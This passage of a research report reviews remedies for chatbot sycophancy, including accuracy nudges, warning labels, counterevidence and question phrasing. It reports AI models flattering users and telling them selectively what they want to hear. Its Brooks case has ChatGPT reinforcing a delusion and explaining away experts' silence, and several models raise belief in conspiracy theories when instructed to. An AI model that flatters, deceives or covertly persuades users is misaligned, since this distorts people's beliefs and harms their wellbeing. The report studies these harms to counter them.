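The best evidence that brief interventions can affect belief comes from *Combating misinformation*, in which Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested nine interventions on 33,233 people in the United States. Every intervention was tested with the same true, false and misleading headlines. Many helped people tell the true headlines from the others, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share. But the interventions work in different ways, so this result doesn't mean that a reminder to think about accuracy is enough to change belief.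 Participants were also judging headlines they had just read, not opinions they already held.

Reminders to think about accuracy should fail when people sincerely believe something false, and some evidence suggests they do. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* describes an experiment in which 34,286 people judged headlines about COVID-19. Lin and Pennycook report that an accuracy prompt reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4 percent overall. But according to van der Linden and colleagues, the prompt did not improve what people shared in the countries where they believed more of the misinformation. Pennycook and Rand accept that prompts will not help with misinformation that most of a group believes.

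Someone who has just chatted with an agreeable AI is in much the same position. If the woman with the traffic plan reads a question under the last reply about whether shops really keep their trade, she can think about it carefully and still answer yes, because she has three examples in mind for that view and none against it. The nudge has drawn her attention to accuracy without making her less certain. Answering might even make her more certain, since she has now checked her view and found it sound, though nobody appears to have tested this.

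Accuracy nudges also get people to judge one item at a time, so they are poorly suited to countering a chatbot that strengthens a belief with true but one-sided statements.

Even if the reminder affected entrenched beliefs as much as it affects sharing, it would leave most of a medium-sized increase in belief in place. In the replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the reminder reduced willingness to share false headlines by d = 0.11. If it weakened a belief by that much after a chatbot had strengthened it by d = 0.5, it would undo 0.11 / 0.5, or 22 percent, of the increase. The real figure is probably much lower, because the reminder depends on doubts that the chat may have removed.

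### Where a nudge could still help

Nudges are best suited to moments when someone is about to pass on what a chatbot told them. The woman might paste its list of towns into a neighbourhood group without reading it closely. A reminder at that point could make her notice that one claim looks doubtful and leave it out. Her own view of the plan might not change, but her neighbours would be less likely to pick up a false claim.

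A nudge may also help people who have kept some doubts. Suppose the woman's neighbour had told her about a town where shops closed, and the chat made her think less about it. Asking her to think about accuracy could remind her of it. For the same reason, reminders might help after people see outside evidence, which is how Chae, Groeling and Song used them with fact-checks. If she reads a good report on a failed scheme, a reminder a week later might keep her from forgetting it. The prompts would first have to get her to check outside sources.

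The effect could also depend on whether the wording directs attention to what the chatbot said ("Is this accurate?") or to what is missing ("What might this answer have left out?"). A reminder about missing information helped in Enke's guessing experiment, but those participants, unlike most chatbot users, knew how the computer had selected what to hide.

### The cost to true beliefs

A reminder that made people doubt everything would reduce belief in true claims as well as false ones. Studies of ordinary accuracy nudges have found little sign of this in what people share. Pennycook and Rand, Roozenbeek and colleagues, and Porter and colleagues all found no significant change for true headlines or posts, and neither field trial found a significant fall in the sharing of other content.

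More forceful messages can also make people less willing to share true or harmless posts. Porter and colleagues also tested a message they call a "shove", which told people that misinformation is a serious problem and that they should call out fake news. In their third experiment, it lowered willingness to share false posts by 0.20 on the six-point scale, but it also lowered willingness to share a true post by 0.16 and harmless viral posts by 0.11. In an earlier experiment, it reduced belief in false posts by 0.14 on a four-point scale, but Porter and colleagues do not report its effect on belief in true ones.

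Van der Linden and colleagues warn that any intervention against misinformation may make people somewhat more sceptical of news in general. They add that some of this scepticism may arise because experiments show people more false items than true ones. Chatbot users probably see more true claims than false ones, and many of the opinions chatbots affirm are reasonable. A test of accuracy nudges after agreeable chats would therefore need to include people whose views the evidence supports, and check whether the nudges make them less certain too.

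## Tests of warnings and instruction with agreeable chatbots

Warning people that a chatbot tends to agree with its users slightly lowers their opinion of it. It is still unclear whether such warnings also weaken the beliefs the chatbot has strengthened, because any effect was too small for the main experiment to detect reliably. Warnings have worked much better with chatbots that try to change people's minds, cutting persuasion by as much as half.

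### Three banners above a chat about a quarrel

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited people who had experienced a dispute like one of four examples, which included leaving someone out and interfering in someone else's business. Participants discussed their own dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to regard their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no banner, and three other groups each saw a different banner that stayed above the chat for all eight rounds.

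The table shows what each banner told people and how it changed their beliefs and intentions compared with no label. The figures are values of d with 95 percent confidence intervals. An effective warning would weaken people's belief that they were in the right and make them more willing to repair the relationship.

| Label | What it told people | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair |
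|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | "This chatbot is AI, not human." | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Sycophancy | The chatbot is AI and may "validate you even when you are wrong" | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Impact | The same, plus a mention of harm to "social relationships and well-being" | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The sycophancy and impact labels lowered trust in the chatbot's ethics (d = −0.18 and −0.16). They also lowered trust in its performance, how objective it seemed and people's willingness to use it again, though slightly less (d between −0.11 and −0.15). So at least some people read these labels and took them seriously.

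Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence, but the contrast in their data is less sharp. The impact label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the belief that one was in the right by 0.09. Only the change in objectivity is statistically significant, but the two changes are nearly the same size, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not report testing whether they differ. Their conclusion is better supported for willingness to repair, which the impact label left almost unchanged.

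The labels' wording may also have limited their effect. Someone who is sure she behaved well can believe that a chatbot validates people "even when you are wrong" and still think the warning doesn't apply to her.

### How much benefit the results allow

Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues chose d = 0.15 as the smallest effect they would count as meaningful. They would conclude that a label worked if the whole interval for its effect lay on the helpful side of zero, and that it had no meaningful benefit if the helpful end of the interval fell short of 0.15.

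None of the six results in the table shows that a label worked. The effects of the basic and impact labels on willingness to repair meet the test for no meaningful benefit. The other four results are inconclusive by the study's rules. For two of these, the effects of the sycophancy and impact labels on the belief that one was in the right, the data are consistent with a reduction of 0.19 or 0.20.

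Whether a reduction of 0.09 matters depends on how much the agreeable chatbot had added. Ibrahim and colleagues reused a live-chat design from Cheng and colleagues. In the earlier study, people felt more in the right after an agreeable chat than after a disapproving one, by about d = 0.6. Disapproval probably caused some of that gap, so A − N is likely to be smaller. The table shows the share of A − N that the impact label would have undone under three assumptions.

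| Assumed effect of the agreeable chatbot (d) | Share undone, best estimate | Range the interval allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% | −3% to 33% |
| 0.3 | 30% | −7% to 67% |
| 0.15 | 60% | −13% to 133% |

If the chatbot's agreement accounted for the whole gap, the label undid at most about a third of the agreement's effect. If agreement accounted for half the gap, the label could have undone two-thirds of that effect or none of it.

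The results on willingness to repair also don't rule out a useful effect from a label. The gap between agreeable and disapproving chats was only about d = 0.26, so a label that closed half of it would have an effect of 0.13. Under the rules Ibrahim and colleagues set, that would be too small to count as meaningful, though most people would consider halving the harm a success.

### How many people a clear answer would take

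A common rule of thumb gives the number of people an experiment needs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.15 requires about 700 people per group, the number Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600, and an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400.

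After exclusions, Ibrahim and colleagues had about 650 people per group. If the impact label's true effect on people's belief that they were in the right was −0.09, an experiment of that size had only a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting it. They would have needed about 2,000 people per group to have a good chance.

Researchers could use fewer people if they measured beliefs before the chat as well as after it. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only after the chat whether they were in the right, so differences between disputes added a lot of noise. Adjusting for a starting score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between scores before and after. If r is 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 580 people instead of 1,600. But people who have just given a rating may stick to it to seem consistent, which would hide some of the chatbot's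 effect and some of the remedy's.

### Other warnings and lessons

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that agreeable AI causes in political discussions. Inoculation here means warning people about a form of influence before they meet it. The disappointing results therefore extend beyond quarrels, where feelings about their own conduct might make people unusually hard to persuade.

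Lessons about AI have been studied for less time than lessons about websites. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. This is only indirect evidence, because following a wrong recommendation is a different problem from becoming too sure of one's own opinion. But following a wrong recommendation should be the easier problem to fix, since a user can check the recommendation against a correct answer.

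| Study | Remedy | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Label saying the chatbot is AI | Belief that one was in the right, willingness to repair | No detectable effect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Labels warning of agreement | Belief that one was in the right | Inconclusive, with a best estimate of −0.08 to −0.09 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Labels warning of agreement | Willingness to repair | No meaningful benefit from the impact label, inconclusive for the sycophancy label |
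| Marvel and Ju | Warning labels | Overconfidence about politics | No reduction |
| Puppart and Aru | Short AI literacy lesson | Reliance on wrong recommendations | No reduction |
| No separate result | Lateral reading, or a prompt to check other sources | Belief or certainty after an agreeable chat | Unknown |
| No separate result | Consider-the-opposite instruction | Belief or certainty after an agreeable chat | Unknown |
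| No separate result | Accuracy nudge | Belief or certainty after an agreeable chat | Unknown |

The last three rows list the remedies this report examines. The results for warnings are a poor guide to how well these remedies would work, because a warning label gives people no information to weigh against what the chatbot told them.

### Warnings about a chatbot that argues

Warnings reduce the influence of chatbots that try to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some of their 3,208 American participants before a political conversation that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way". The chatbot then argued against the participant's view, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle. The warning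 reduced attitude change by 48 percent (interval 37 to 60 percent).

That percentage depends on how the results are averaged. On a hundred-point scale, the pooled reduction was 2.06 points, while unwarned people moved by a pooled average of 8.42 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two ways of averaging weight the studies and topics differently, so neither figure is simply wrong, and "between a quarter and a half" is a safer summary.

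Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar reduction with a more detailed disclosure. Their chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and shifted the views of 509 British adults who saw no disclosure by 12.6 points out of 100. The shift was 6.3 points in another group, who saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take and the order to conceal its aim.

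A warning halved the effect of a chatbot that argued against people's views but did little about one that agreed with them. The most plausible reason is that people resist when they realise someone wants to change their mind. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more in their heads. Arguing back against a persuader means defending a view one already holds, which comes naturally, while arguing back against an agreeable chatbot means attacking that view. If the woman with the traffic plan learns that her chatbot flatters people, she has a reason to distrust the chatbot but no new reason to doubt the plan.

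The warnings also differed in content. Orchinik and Rand told people that a chatbot may select its information, which is probably how an agreeable chatbot strengthens political views. The banners in the quarrel experiment mentioned only agreement and validation. A label such as "This chatbot tends to leave out evidence against your view" would be a fairer test of warnings. Knowing exactly how a source is biased helped people a lot in the urn experiment described earlier, although Orchinik and Rand found no significant benefit from also telling people which side the chatbot would take.

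The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to. If the agreeable chatbot made people feel more in the right by d = 0.3, a label that halved this would have an effect of 0.15, which is within the intervals for both the sycophancy and impact labels. The data rule out halving only if the chatbot's effect was well above 0.4.

Some people in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr must have supported the policy before the chat, so the persuader was in effect agreeing with them. They are the closest link between the two kinds of study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure's effect differed by initial support, but the figures they give on this point are for anger and counterarguing. A separate analysis of attitude change among the initial supporters would take little work, since the data already exist.

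### Noticing agreement as it happens

A general warning leaves users to recognise agreement in their own chats, which seems hard. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues thought agreeable chatbots were unbiased, and most of the students repairing machine-learning programs noticed no difference between the agreeable and corrective chatbots. Even the 106 experts surveyed by Meryl Ye and colleagues differed substantially over which behaviours count as sycophancy, though 94.3 percent agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems.

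Some users notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users often noticed stock praise, such as the chatbot calling an ordinary question "Fantastic". Others tested the chatbot with business ideas they knew were bad, or pretended to be a different person. Some compared its answers with Google searches, books or rival chatbots, and one advised checking at least three independent sources.

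Posts in a forum thread about flattery show that some people already use outside sources to expose it without being prompted. But such a thread attracts people who have noticed flattery, so the posts can't show how many users never do. Most of the methods also require the user to be suspicious already, and they work best on gushing praise. They would miss a calm reply that mentions three successful towns and omits the others.

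Noticing that a chatbot is one-sided may not be enough either. Briana Vecchione, Meryl Ye and others followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, some of them through a four-week diary study. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), they report that participants said one-sided validation distorted their view of things, but kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. Other support was often unavailable or too expensive, and a warning would not change that.

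One alternative is to warn people while a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested this on about 150 people. Some got a warning before the conversation and others during it, with or without an added task meant to make them stop and think. None of the versions made people more aware of the manipulation, but the warning during the conversation, without the task, reduced how often people went along with the chatbot.

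That result could be a fluke, since each group had around 30 people. If it holds up, it is the reverse of the banner experiment, because behaviour changed but awareness did not. It is also weak evidence against prompts to reflect, since only the version without one worked.

Showing people specific tactics affects their opinions more than a general banner does. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that disclosed a chatbot's manipulative tactics made people rate the chatbot as much less ethical (d = −0.85) and less reliable (d = −0.78), and reduced how far their beliefs shifted. This chatbot was manipulative rather than agreeable, so the result has the same limits as the persuasion studies.

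Alerts about agreement would need software that can recognise it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, studied a blatant form of agreement, where a model that normally calls something good calls it bad once the user says they prefer the opposite. They asked 17 models about 600 everyday topics. Reversal rates ranged from 5 to 56 percent across models, and more capable models tended to reverse less. Pooled across models, the rate was 32 percent for relationships and 7 percent for the environment, which fits the idea that a chatbot can be fairly balanced on policy but indulgent about a quarrel.

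Jiang and colleagues then trained detectors that were given only the reply. On OpenAI's models, the detector that performed best overall classified 62 percent of replies correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Those models reversed their position in about 12 percent of replies. If the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of reply, out of 1,000 replies it would correctly flag about 75 of the 120 reversals and wrongly flag about 330 of the other 880. Fewer than one in five alerts would be correct, so users would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

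A chatbot's maker could do better, because it can ask the model the same question without the user's opinion and compare the answers. Jiang and colleagues used that comparison to label their data. Running it for every reply would take extra computing, and it would still miss a chatbot that keeps its position but mentions only the facts a user will like.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. As examples of US lawmakers' interest in warnings, Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on features considered unsafe for minors.

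A label that only identifies a chatbot as AI barely changes the chatbot's influence. The basic banner in the quarrel experiment had no detectable effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr have firmer evidence from a prominent label modelled on the EU's own design. People who saw it moved by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 for those who saw none, and the analysis ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction (d = 0.15). Although 97.8 percent of people remembered the label, it gave them no new information, since at least 98 percent of participants in every group, labelled or not, said they had talked to an AI chatbot.

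Such labels may still be worth having for other reasons, such as when people could mistake an AI for a person, but they should not count as protection against the effects of a chatbot's agreement. These experiments also don't show how minors would respond to any label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited adults, and about 60 percent of the participants in the quarrel experiment were between 25 and 44.

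Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people. A chatbot working for a campaign could similarly disclose its purpose and instructions. This is harder to apply to an agreeable chatbot, which usually has no campaign behind it and no written instruction to flatter users. Its tendency to agree comes largely from training that rewards replies people like. A company could instead publish how often its chatbot sides with users in standard tests and show users the figure. Regulators would have to be able to audit the figure, because a company that tests its own chatbot has an interest in reporting a low number.

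## Supplying the opposing evidence instead of asking people to find it

People usually become less sure of a belief when they receive specific evidence against it, and in one experiment they were still less sure two months later. Prompts and warnings have generally had smaller effects. But researchers have tested supplying evidence mainly on conspiracy theories that people already believed and on a policy few people have firm views about. It is uncertain how well this approach would work on an opinion that an agreeable chatbot had just strengthened.

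### Arguing against conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought facts could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories because such beliefs met a psychological need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A comparison group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

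The conversation lowered belief on a 0-to-100 scale by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. People who had the conversation lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first experiment, they rated the theory again after ten days and after two months, and neither rating differed significantly from the one they gave right after the conversation. Even if everyone who missed the follow-ups had gone back to their starting belief, the reduction would have been 12.7 points.

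The effect was smaller for people who cared most about their theory. Among those who rated it extremely important to their worldview, belief fell 5.8 points more than in the comparison group.

Tailoring the evidence to each person probably helps. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in new conspiracy theories more than an unrelated chat or a fixed fact sheet did.

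### Facts against tone

A conversation like this contains facts, but also politeness, attention and a lot of text. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026) tested the effect of removing these features one at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, who all rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
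|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| The chatbot had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The chatbot had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the original. It still told people their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. With someone who believed the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks, for example, it might talk about the victims and first responders.

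Warmth made no detectable difference. The version told to inform people did much less to build rapport than the original but worked about as well. Across conversations, belief fell further when the chatbot used more evidence and cited more sources, but not when it built more rapport.

A second experiment, with 903 people, replaced the conversation with a single message that answered each person's reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. *Just the Facts* estimates that, after adjusting for starting beliefs, the message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent).

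Tone may still matter somewhat. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the original effect. The version without facts also left out sources and added stories, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of facts.

What the evidence contains seems to matter more than who supplies it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with a language model also reduced these beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI.

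These results fit the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts made political views more extreme but validation alone did not. The results are less informative about quarrels, where there may be few facts to supply beyond the other person's account.

Supplying evidence also helps because few people look for it themselves. In the earlier example, 12 percent of users checked other sources and lowered their belief by d = 0.3, for an average effect of 0.036. If the same evidence appeared in the chat and 80 percent of users read it, the average effect would be 0.24, which would undo nearly half of a 0.5 increase in belief.

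### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

A company could also work counterarguments into ordinary chats without telling anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared this with open persuasion. They recruited 3,160 voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot and then used it for eight more.

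During those eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hints moved it by 0.034. Velez and colleagues also calculated how many people would have changed sides in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved 21 percent of people towards the chatbot's side, compared with 1 percent for the hints. The interval for the hints was −1.6 to 3.7, so they may have had no effect on the vote.

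The hints failed partly because people seldom saw them. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The hints were also brief, with about 54 words in sentences that named basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for hints saw over twice as many as people with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

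So a chatbot that occasionally offers counterpoints in unrelated chats would probably not help the woman with the traffic plan much. She would need a substantial answer while discussing the plan.

Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, so its effect may not have lasted. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and about 60 percent of that shift (0.10) remained three weeks later.

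### Size and durability compared

The table compares these results with those for remedies that rely on the user. Effects are in standard deviations, and the effect in the training row is on a skill rather than on opinion.

| Study | What people received or did | Outcome | Effect | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conversation against a conspiracy theory | Belief in the theory | 0.79 to 1.15 | Two months, no significant fading |
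| *Just the Facts* | One tailored message | Belief in the theory | 0.69 | None |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | Support for a policy | 0.36 | None |
| Siebert and Siebert | Writing three counterarguments | Belief left after a retraction | 0.43 | None |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues | Accuracy reminder | Willingness to share false headlines | 0.11 | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Label warning of agreement | Belief that one was in the right | 0.08 to 0.09, not significant | None |
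| Fendt and colleagues | Training in lateral reading | Searching and judging sources | 0.55 on average | About six weeks in the Canadian study |

The figures for conspiracy theories look larger than they should because these experiments admitted only people who rated their theory in the upper half of the scale, which limited the spread of starting scores to about 15 points. With a spread of 25 points, the reductions in the 2024 experiments would have been effects of about 0.5 to 0.7, still larger than those of most of the other remedies.

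A fairer comparison is between remedies for the same kind of belief. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 systematic review, found that prompting people to think analytically also lowered belief in conspiracy theories, but only slightly. This suggests that the large effects come from the evidence, not from conspiracy beliefs being unusually easy to change.

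### Why lowering a belief is not the same as undoing a rise

None of these experiments shows that people give up certainty they gained from an agreeable chatbot. The participants already held their beliefs before the experiments, and no chatbot had just praised their reasoning and given them new arguments.

The closest evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued either for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants who had heard the case for the theory that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8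 points below where it had started.

If N is starting belief, the correction undid about 140 percent of the rise. In a second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, it undid roughly 130 percent. So people can quickly lose a belief that a chatbot has just given them.

An agreeable chatbot is a harder case than this experiment, whose participants had started out unsure and had held their stronger belief for only minutes. They also learned that the chatbot had misled them, which is a much stronger warning than any label, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence alone changed their beliefs. About a quarter of the chatbot's checkable claims were false, so the second conversation had specific errors to correct. If an agreeable chatbot makes only true statements, a correction has to supply what the chatbot left out.

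A better test would use opinions that participants already hold and assign the participants to four groups. Two groups would talk to an agreeable chatbot and two would have an unrelated chat. One group from each pair would then read a message containing the main evidence that an agreeable chatbot tends to omit. This would show what share of the agreeable chatbot's effect the message undoes, and whether the message works less well on people who have just heard that they are right. Nobody should learn beforehand that the agreeable chatbot was biased, and all four groups should rate their beliefs again some weeks later.

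The message would also have to be the right strength. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot made political views more extreme by 2.68 points. The single message in *Just the Facts* lowered belief by about 10.3 points compared with an unrelated chat. A message that strong would remove almost four times as much extremity as the chatbot had added, so one a quarter as strong would remove nearly all of the added extremity. Overcorrecting is fine if the belief is false, but it would leave someone with a well-supported view less sure than they ought to be.

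### Asking a question instead of stating a view

Users can also get more opposing evidence from their current chatbot by changing how they write to it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten statements, ranging from a plain claim to "I am convinced that...", and gave the questions and statements, 440 prompts in all, to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

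Replies to statements scored clearly higher for sycophancy than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Replies were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain.

Dubois and colleagues then tried to make the replies to statements less sycophantic. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much each method lowered the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy.

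| Method | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|
| A separate model turns the statement into a question first | 81% |
| The same model turns it into a question, then answers | 62% |
| The model has instructions to answer "without being sycophantic" | 46% |

Phrasing a prompt as a question doesn't help much if the user has already revealed a preference. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models for yes-or-no answers about personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the models. Sounding unsure didn't help either. Models agreed more often with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?", perhaps because it is easier to agree that something may be true.

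The woman should therefore ask "How do car-free town centres affect shops?" and not mention that she supports the plan.

Neither experiment involved real users, so we don't know whether their beliefs would change. The graders in the first experiment looked for flattery, validation and excessive agreement, not for missing facts. If rewording removes the praise but leaves the same one-sided examples, a user's certainty may not fall. The broader chatbot answers that Leung and Urminsky tested did change average beliefs, which is encouraging.

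### Asking a second chatbot

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025. He came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article from August 2025, reports that he had no history of mental illness.

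The New York Times found that Brooks had asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. Every conversation had a small-print notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Brooks also looked for outside opinions. A close friend told him he might be onto something. He wrote to security experts and government agencies, but almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious.

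The silence began to weaken Brooks's certainty, according to Michigan Public (2026). He then took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they weren't possible, and his belief collapsed. When he confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

Brooks's case shows that a person can abandon a belief an agreeable chatbot has built up over weeks, and that a second chatbot can play a part. It also shows that small print and repeated questions to the same chatbot can fail. It can't show how often a second chatbot would help, or whether Brooks, who already had doubts, would have given up the belief without one. Reporters are also more likely to hear from people who have given up such beliefs. And a knowledgeable source could reject his claim outright, which isn't true of most opinions about traffic or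 politics.

Another user might get a worse second opinion than Brooks did. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested how five models responded to delusional beliefs in conversations of different lengths. Gemini 3 Pro (a later version of the chatbot that helped Brooks), GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast tended to go along with the delusions, and generally did worse as the conversation grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were much safer, and intervened more strongly in longer conversations. DelusionEval, a test from Stanford University, found some harmful behaviour in every GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen model it covered, and newer models were not consistently better.

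It therefore seems sensible to start a new chat, ask a neutral question and leave out the first chatbot's praise. If the second chatbot also tends to side with users, its disagreement will be stronger evidence than its agreement.

### Whether people would accept it

People prefer being supported to being contradicted. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people rated the open conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about autumn. Even the group that got only hints was slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

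People can still learn from a chatbot they consider biased, since the open conversation changed many minds. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that a chatbot would argue with them made no clear difference. A reputation for taking political sides may reduce a chatbot's influence more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions and persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased.

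Participants in these experiments were paid or recruited to sit through the counterarguments. Ordinary users can close the window or switch to a friendlier chatbot, so a company would have a commercial reason to keep the opposing evidence short or make it optional. An optional button would have the same problem described earlier, that few people click.

### The same method can spread falsehoods

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a chatbot promoting conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 13.6 points, about as much as a chatbot arguing against them lowered it (12.1 points). People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

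Telling the model to use only accurate information considerably reduced how much it raised belief in the theories, to 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0. But only about 6 percent of its claims for the theories were clearly false, so it still misled people mostly with true statements, as an agreeable chatbot can.

Safeguards also differ between companies. When the researchers told newer models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

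Whoever writes the opposing evidence can therefore mislead people as easily as correct them. If the woman's chatbot adds a paragraph about towns where trade fell and she can't check them elsewhere, she has to trust that the company chose those towns fairly, even though it left them out the first time.
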